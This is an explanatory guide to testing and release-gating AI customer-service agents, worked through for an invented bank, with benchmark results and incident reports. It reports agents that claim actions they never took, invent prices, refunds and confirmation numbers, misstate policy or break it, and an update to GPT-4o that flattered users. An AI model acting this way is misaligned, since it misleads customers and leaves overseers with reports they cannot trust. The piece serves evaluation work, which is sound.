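| Execution consistency | The actions the agent claims with those it took | It says it has looked for suspicious payments, but it has not |
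| Data faithfulness | The data the agent received with the data it reports | It reads out the wrong account balance |

In all four examples, card 4417 could end up cancelled with one replacement on order, so a check of the final state alone would pass the run. Cao and colleagues also check whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. Each of the six checks scores 1 or 0, and so does the benchmark's verdict. The *gated score* is their product:

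gated score = success × check 1 × check 2 × … × check 6

A single zero makes the product zero. If the service does everything correctly except that it invents a free replacement, the average of the seven scores is 86%, but the gated score is 0.

The researchers ran three models four times on each of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. GPT-5 graded the runs.

| Model | Shop: success | Shop: gated | Airline: success | Airline: gated |
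|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes involved at least one violation, depending on the model and the tasks. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by seven points on ordinary success but lost by 11 on the gated score. A shop that chose between them on ordinary success would have picked the model that more often invented prices and confirmation numbers. Gating had an even larger effect on consistency, cutting GPT-5's chance of succeeding four times in a row on a shop task from 58% to 24%.

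The violations differed by model. On the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common problem was taking actions the policy forbade, Kimi-K2-Thinking's was misstating the policy, and Mistral-Large-3's was misreporting data, including wrong refund calculations and invented flight details. Engineers would fix these problems in different ways, so the separate checks are worth keeping after the gated score is calculated.

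### How far to trust the violation rates

Cao and colleagues checked many of GPT-5's verdicts. They read all 131 airline runs that succeeded but contained a flagged violation, and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. They also confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 other flagged errors. For violations involving an unnecessary or forbidden action, they used code to compare the agent's actions with the expected ones, and the results supported about 90% of the verdicts.

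All these checks measure the grader's precision, not how many violations it missed, because nobody systematically read the successful runs it had cleared. GPT-5 had about 120 successful airline runs. The grader flagged 32 of them, and people confirmed 30. If the grader had missed violations in a tenth of the other 88, the true share would be about 32%, not 27%. GPT-5 was also grading its own runs, and if it was more lenient with them than with other models' runs, its lead is overstated. A random sample of cleared runs from each model, like the bank's sample of unflagged conversations, would help show how many violations the grader missed and whether it favored GPT-5.

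The benchmark also adds some uncertainty. Cao and colleagues found tasks that left out a legitimate way to help the customer, and runs that succeeded by accident because the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could act.

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, found far fewer violations with a narrower definition, using code to check only the agent's actions on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Between 95% and 99% of successful runs broke no rule, although another model broke a rule in 17 of its 98 passing runs. *NOMOS* (2026) offers a reason for the high compliance rates. When an agent on these tasks makes a forbidden cancellation or change, the final database is usually wrong, so the benchmark has already failed the run. Comparing final states can't detect false statements to the customer, which make up much of what Cao and colleagues counted. The models and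 tasks also differed, so the results don't conflict. They suggest that a bank that already compares final states will learn most from checking what the service says and whether it breaks rules in ways that leave no trace in the database, as with the rule on identity.

Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that their gate treats all violations alike. A service scores zero whether it cancels a card before checking identity or tells a customer "four working days" when the page lists five. If engineers eliminated every unauthorised cancellation but the same runs still contained small misstatements, the gated score wouldn't change. Multiplying six checks also compounds the grader's wrongful rejections, as does failing an answer for any unsupported claim.

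### Weighting failures by severity

Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk. Rabanser and colleagues already do this with their weights for low, medium and high severity. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations),

where each task counts only its worst violation. As a rough version for the bank, suppose a wrong answer has low severity, a failed account change or handoff has medium severity, and a missed refusal has high severity.

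| Failure | Weight | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.25 | 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 | 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 |
| Failed account change | 0.5 | 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| Failed handoff | 0.5 | 36 × 0.5 = 18 | 45 × 0.5 = 22.5 |
| Missed refusal | 1 | 18 × 1 = 18 | 27 × 1 = 27 |
| Total harm | | 51 | 56.75 |

The weights put A ahead, which seems right. But someone at the bank could reasonably argue that a wrong answer about charges is a medium-severity failure, because it costs customers money, and that a handoff note with one missing item is a low-severity one. With those two changes, B wins with the lower total, 47.75 to A's 49.5. A team that wanted to release B could probably find defensible weights that favoured it.

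The scale is also arbitrary. With weights from 0.25 to 1, the worst failure counts as only four times as bad as the mildest. Earlier, the bank estimated that a wrongly frozen card costs 20 and a wrong transfer costs 10,000, or 500 times as much. Weighting failures by estimated cost would be more realistic, but one disputed estimate could then determine the whole result.

Even with perfect weights, fewer minor failures could offset more severe ones. Under the first set of weights, a new version that corrected all 30 of A's wrong answers but missed five more refusals would score 48.5, which is better than A's 51 because lower scores are better. Rabanser and colleagues' formula also allows offsetting. An agent that causes serious harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint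 and cite aviation as a precedent, where the US regulator's target for catastrophic errors is one per billion flight hours, however well the aircraft performs otherwise.

An ordinary average also depends on a choice of weights, because it gives every failure a weight of one. Severity weights are better than equal weights for deciding which faults to repair first. To compare two versions, the bank should choose several reasonable sets of weights before it sees the results, then try each set. If the ranking changes between sets, as it does here, the bank can't use the weighted total to choose a version.

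### The case for a single score

A single score is still useful. Rabanser and colleagues combine most of their measures because people need to compare agents, and a bank choosing among 15 models can't easily rank them on a dozen measures. Few models will be best on every measure, so someone has to decide how much each should count. Agreeing on a formula in advance at least makes that decision visible. Without one, a team can pick whichever measure happened to improve.

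An average is also steadier than its parts. A's 90.1% has a margin of error of about two points either way, compared with about 12 for its 70% on refusals. If the bank tests a new version every week, the refusal rate will vary even when nothing has changed, and the overall score is more likely to reveal a small, general decline. A board or a newspaper will also remember one number but probably not twelve. But the steadiness comes largely from the 600 easy questions, so the score is most precise about the cases where a failure matters least.

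### What to report beside the average

The bank can keep its headline score if it prints the results that could change the decision next to it.

| Result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| Average of the four groups | 79.8% | 74.9% |
| Worst group | Handoffs, 54 of 90 | Handoffs, 45 of 90 |
| Missed refusals | 18 of 60 | 27 of 60 |

Counts are better than percentages for rare, serious cases, because "27 of 60" shows both that the problem is large and that the sample is small. The bank should also list each high-severity failure with a sentence on what happened, because 18 missed refusals might include one caller who obtained a card number or 17 who did, with the rest learning only that an account existed.

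Below the four groups, the bank should report results by type of account, product and customer, with the number of cases in each. It can't report on groups that nobody labelled, so people have to label the test cases when they write them. With enough groups, one will look bad by chance, so if a small group has a poor result, the bank should write and run more cases of that kind before drawing a conclusion.

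Among runs with the right outcome, the bank should report the share that broke a procedure, separated by check and severity. A service that cancelled the right card but skipped the identity check in three runs needs fixing before release, while a fix for misquoting a delivery time in three runs could probably wait.

A comparison of versions should also list the cases that one passed and the other failed. B's nine fewer correct refusals could mean that it failed nine cases that A had passed and gained none. If the two versions were equally good, so that each changed case was equally likely to go either way, a split that lopsided would occur about 0.4% of the time. It would therefore be strong evidence that the new instructions weakened the service's refusals. But B could also have lost 15 cases and gained six, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if the versions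 were equally good. In that case, the engineers should run more trials and read the 15 newly failed cases first.

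## Combining the checks into a release decision

The invented bank still has to use these results to decide whether to release the new version, block it or look more closely. It should write the rules for that decision before it runs the tests, because people who want to launch can usually find a reason to excuse a result they have already seen.

### The order of the checks

Contract checks come first and cover every run. They take few resources, and a version that changes cards before checking identity needs repair however good its answers are. The bank then scores groundedness for every answer that makes a claim about its policies or the customer's records. This score doesn't apply to greetings or questions such as "Which card do you mean?" The test case should specify which requests need an answer based on documents, because if the bank graded only the runs in which the service had searched,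 it would miss answers the service gave from memory. Experts then read the suspected serious failures and a random sample of the other runs, and the bank weights the results as it did when estimating the failures its grader had missed.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate that an IT consulting firm uses for its clients' document-based services. Every measure has a mode. In *block* mode, a failure in a single case stops the release of the whole version. In *review* mode, a failure sends the case to a person, and in *observe* mode it only appears in the report. A failure on a fixed list, such as leaked personal data, also blocks the whole version, even if someone has set the measure to *observe* by mistake.

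Missing evidence never counts as a pass. If a grader returns a score that software can't read, a person reviews the case, because recording a zero would make a grader failure look like a bad answer. *AgentAssay* (2026) likewise requires manual review when a test is inconclusive or the tests cover too little.

Zeloni and colleagues let a model grader block a release only after comparing it with human labels from the client's own field, preferably on 100 cases or more. They tested two older models on 1,200 answers from a public collection. GPT-4.1-nano's output was perfectly formatted and its explanations were plausible, but its AUROC for detecting unsupported answers was only 0.603, little better than guessing. GPT-4o reached 0.783 overall, but ranged from 0.620 to 0.883 depending on the subject. The bank's grader passes 40% of bad answers, so for now it should run in review mode.

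### When the checks disagree

| Conflict | Which verdict prevails | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| A contract check fails a run that experts consider correct | The contract check, until the rule's owner changes the rule | Wrong rule |
| Experts find a serious failure in a run that passed every contract check | The experts | Missing rule |
| A contract check fails a run whose answer the model grader passes | The contract check | Often none, because they examine different evidence |
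| The grader passes an answer that experts fail | The experts | Criteria too loose |
| The grader fails an answer that experts pass | The experts, once a second expert agrees | Criteria too strict, or a wrong label |

A contract failure stands until someone changes the rule, because otherwise a team could dismiss failures one by one just before a launch. If the rule is wrong, its owner corrects it and the bank rechecks every stored trace, including those that passed. Anthropic gives an example of a faulty rule from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Some of METR's tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

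Code checks and a model grader can disagree often without either being faulty. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, compared a release gate's verdicts with a model grader's on 60 cases from a marketing assistant and found little agreement (kappa = 0.13). The gate failed some runs because the reply was slow or the request went to the wrong component, and neither problem was visible in the text. The grader found poor content that the gate's checks had missed.

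The last row requires a second expert because people overlook unsupported sentences, as Zhang, Feng and Zhou found when they rechecked summaries that people had labelled faithful.

Experts may also object to a release without being able to name a broken rule. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that did well in automated tests and a small user trial. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, found that it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and withdrew it within days. None of the release tests had measured this behaviour. OpenAI now says it will block launches on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good. At the bank, an expert's unexplained objection should at least delay the release while someone reads more traces.

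### A scorecard for the bank

The requirements below are as fictional as the bank.

| Type | Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Card details, balances or money given to someone with no right to them | None in at least 299 different refusal cases |
| Gate | Card or account changed before the identity check or without agreement | None in any run |
| Gate | Wrong card, account or customer changed | None in any run |
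| Gate | Action reported to the customer but absent from the write log | None in any run |
| Gate | Restriction missing from a handoff note | None in any run |
| Gate | Missing trace or unreadable verdict | None unresolved |
| Minimum | Questions answered fully, with every material claim supported | 95% |
| Minimum | Account changes completed correctly | 97% |
| Minimum | Requests correctly refused | 95% |
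| Minimum | Permitted requests not wrongly refused | 98% |
| Minimum | Due handoffs completed with all six items | 90% |
| Tracked | Overall success, average groundedness, search precision, time and cost per conversation | None |

A gate covers harm that no number of good answers can offset. If the service sends a new customer's card to a hotel when it should have refused, it breaks a policy but may not expose anyone's account, so the error counts only against the 95% minimum. The minimums also block the release of a service that passes the gates by doing nothing. Where a rate depends on the model grader, the bank uses the corrected rate. The bank only tracks overall success, so a high overall rate can't make up for a missed minimum.

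Version A clearly fails, with 70% on refusals and 60% on handoffs, and version B does worse on both. The bank could still release a smaller service that only answers general questions. With no tools for reading or changing accounts, it couldn't reveal a balance or cancel the wrong card. It would need its own tests, but it could pass them much sooner.

Separate requirements mattered in Maiorano's study of 38 test runs of the marketing assistant. The gate had targets for success, context tracking, speed, safety and citing sources. It rejected a version if any measure fell below 70% of its target and held it for review if the miss was smaller. Two versions were rejected, and both would have been released without the citation target. A bank would need stricter limits, because with the safety target at 95%, a version could fail a third of its safety tests and still only be held for review.

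### Public benchmarks that use gates

Some current benchmarks also withhold credit for otherwise good work. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives agents 120 legal tasks. Three models grade each piece of work against a list of criteria, and the score is the share of graders that mark every criterion as met. If the work contains a *material hallucination*, an invention that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, the task scores zero.

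| System | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Medium) | 90.5% | 0.03 | 8.1% |

Of the four, Muse Spark met the largest share of criteria but came well behind Astra for Law. GPT-6.2 Astra at its medium setting rarely invented anything material but scored only 8.1%, so avoiding hallucinations isn't enough either.

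Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes a gated test of office work, with 657 tasks across 40 simulated applications. Code checks the final state against nearly 12,000 conditions. Some are objectives the agent must achieve, and others are guardrails, which hold at the start and must still hold at the end. The score is the share of objectives completed without breaking a guardrail. Every model tested at the July launch broke some guardrails, and the best score was 48.6%. Gemini 4 Neon leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, with 79.3%, but it completes about 94% of objectives when violations are ignored. Gemma 3 models have the fewest violations, but they are much older and probably attempt less.

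### How much evidence a gate needs

Suppose the service passes all 60 refusal cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a service correctly refuses in all 60 test cases that call for a refusal, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of missed refusals is about 4.9%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n, where n is the number of test cases. If 100 of every 10,000 live requests call for a refusal, the perfect test result is compatible with up to about five missed refusals per 10,000 requests.

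Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 cases without a failure, and showing one below 0.1% takes 2,995. The bank therefore has to write at least 239 more refusal cases. It would need almost 30,000 cases for a mistake that must happen less than once in 10,000 times, such as sending a large transfer to the wrong person. It makes more sense to have the payment system block large transfers until a person approves them.

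A single failure raises the number of cases needed.

| Failures seen | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

*CORE-RL* (2026) gives similar figures for a looser standard. Showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two.

The bank must choose a row before testing starts. If it starts with 299 cases and adds 174 more whenever it sees exactly one failure, a service that fails 1% of the time will pass in about 7.6% of tests, not 5%. The 299-case test allows no failures, so even a service that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. The scorecard still uses this limit because the bank has to investigate any leak of card details it finds, whatever the overall rate.

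These calculations assume that the cases are independent, that they resemble real requests, that the checks catch every failure, and that the bank releases exactly the version it tested. If a grader missed 40% of failures, a clean result on 299 cases would only show that the failure rate is below about 1.7%. This is a good reason to use code for gates wherever possible. After engineers repair a failure, the bank also needs to test cases the engineers haven't seen, because they may have fixed the examples without fixing the problem.

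Running the 60 refusal cases five times each gives 300 runs, but it doesn't give 300 cases. If the service always obeys a caller who claims to be a customer's lawyer, and no case includes such a caller, further runs won't reveal it. Kaur uses a standard correction for related results:

effective number of cases = runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per case, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five runs per case, the 300 runs count as 60 cases if ρ is 1 and about 100 if ρ is 0.5.

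*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, proposes methods for separating the sources of variation in test results. As Executive Gov explains, it distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. Repeating the same questions improves the estimate of the first, but a good estimate of the second requires more questions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 responses per model from 90 prompts and predicted incidents by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of requests. This prediction is useful only if live requests resemble those 90 prompts.

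Repeated runs still help find cases with unstable results. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict from a single run of Llama 3.1 8B differed from the majority verdict of 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts. A gate should therefore count a failure in any run, even if the other four succeed.

Kaur also warns that published results can mix up failures per prompt with failures per response. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful result for four of 328 prompts, but the researchers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out the failure rate per response, which is what a user would experience.

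### Comparing versions on the same cases

Small tests do not reliably detect modest declines. Zeloni and colleagues simulated a new version whose true success rate was five percentage points lower than the old one's. A simple rule released the new version if its measured success rate was no more than three points below the old version's. With 200 cases, this rule released the worse version 29% of the time. The researchers' stricter rule, based on the estimated probability of a real decline, released it 22% of the time but also blocked 24% of versions that were no worse.

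The simulation gave the two versions unrelated results. In practice, the bank can run both on the same cases, with the same documents, starting database, simulated customer and graders. Cases that both versions pass or both fail then drop out of the comparison. If g cases improve and l get worse among n, the difference is (g − l)/n, with a margin of error of roughly

1.96 × √(g + l) / n.

Suppose that 34 of the bank's 1,000 cases improve from version A to version B and 26 get worse. Version B's success rate is then 0.8 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. The margin would be 2.6 points if the two versions had been tested on different cases. If the bank runs each case several times, it should compare the two versions' success rates on each case and still count 1,000 cases, not several thousand.

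The bank should make this comparison within each kind of request, because a change in instructions can help one kind and harm another. Commey showed this in a January 2026 experiment that tested small models on the same set of cases, 30 for each of three kinds of request. These are the numbers of cases that Qwen 2.5 7B passed.

| Kind of task | Original instructions | General rules added | Full "improved" instructions |
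|---|---|---|---|
| Extract data in a strict format | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answer from documents | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Follow other instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Total out of 90 | 50 | 48 | 65 |

The full instructions raised the total by 15, but ten fewer document answers passed. With the general rules, the number of document answers that passed fell from 26 to 9, a drop too large to dismiss as chance. At most four document cases could have improved, in which case 21 got worse. If the two sets of instructions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

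That calculation treats the cases as independent, but Commey generated half of them from templates based on the other 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears. Under the full instructions, Llama 3 8B fell from 19 to 16 on document answers, which could easily be chance.

A similar problem reached customers in April 2026. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic told its programming agent to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline in quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing instructions one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models when the length limits were in place. Anthropic withdrew the limits four days after release. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the agent's instructions.

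### After launch

The bank should first release a new version to a small, randomly chosen share of conversations. Each stage should end after a set number of conversations, not a set number of days, so that the sample is large enough to be informative. If the service handles 10,000 conversations a week and 5% go to the new version, a failure that affects one conversation in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing in the first week. Contract checks that don't need a known answer run on every live conversation, and experts continue their sampling.

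It also helps to release one change at a time and record the version in every trace. Anthropic's brevity instruction was one of three changes that harmed quality that spring. Each affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general decline. Another of the three was a bug that appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. It had passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

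Quality can fall even if nobody changes the service. Each test case lists the documents it needs, so when a policy page changes, the bank can find the affected cases, update their expected answers and rerun them. If the card system changes, the bank should rerun every case that uses it and reread the contracts. The bank should also run a fixed set of reliable cases every day. Anthropic recommends keeping such a set close to a 100% pass rate, so that any decline points to something broken. Zeloni and colleagues warn that model providers can change a hosted model without notice, which affects the grader as well as the service. If customers start asking about a new kind of account, old test results provide little evidence of how well the service handles those requests.

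The bank should turn every confirmed incident into a test case, remove the customer's personal details, and have someone who understands the cause write several variants. These cases belong in the daily set. Adding them to the sample used to estimate the failure rate would distort the estimate, because the bank chose them for having failed. A growing test set also makes scores harder to compare over time. Maiorano's test set grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, and the success rate fell as the set became more demanding. The bank should run the old version of the service on the new cases before concluding that the service has got worse.

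The bank also needs stopping rules, agreed before launch.

| What happens | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Card details or money reach the wrong person once | Switches off the tool involved and sends those requests to staff |
| The service cancels a wrong card once | Does the same for cancellations until engineers find the cause |
| Two expert samples in a row fall below a minimum rate | Returns to the previous version |
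| Traces or contract checks stop arriving | Sends all account changes to staff |

The person on duty should be able to apply these rules without asking the team that built the service. Switching off one tool is faster than replacing the whole version and leaves customers able to ask questions. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, it first changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, because fully restoring the old version took about 24 hours. The bank should rehearse both steps before launch and decide what happens to a customer whose card replacement is in progress.
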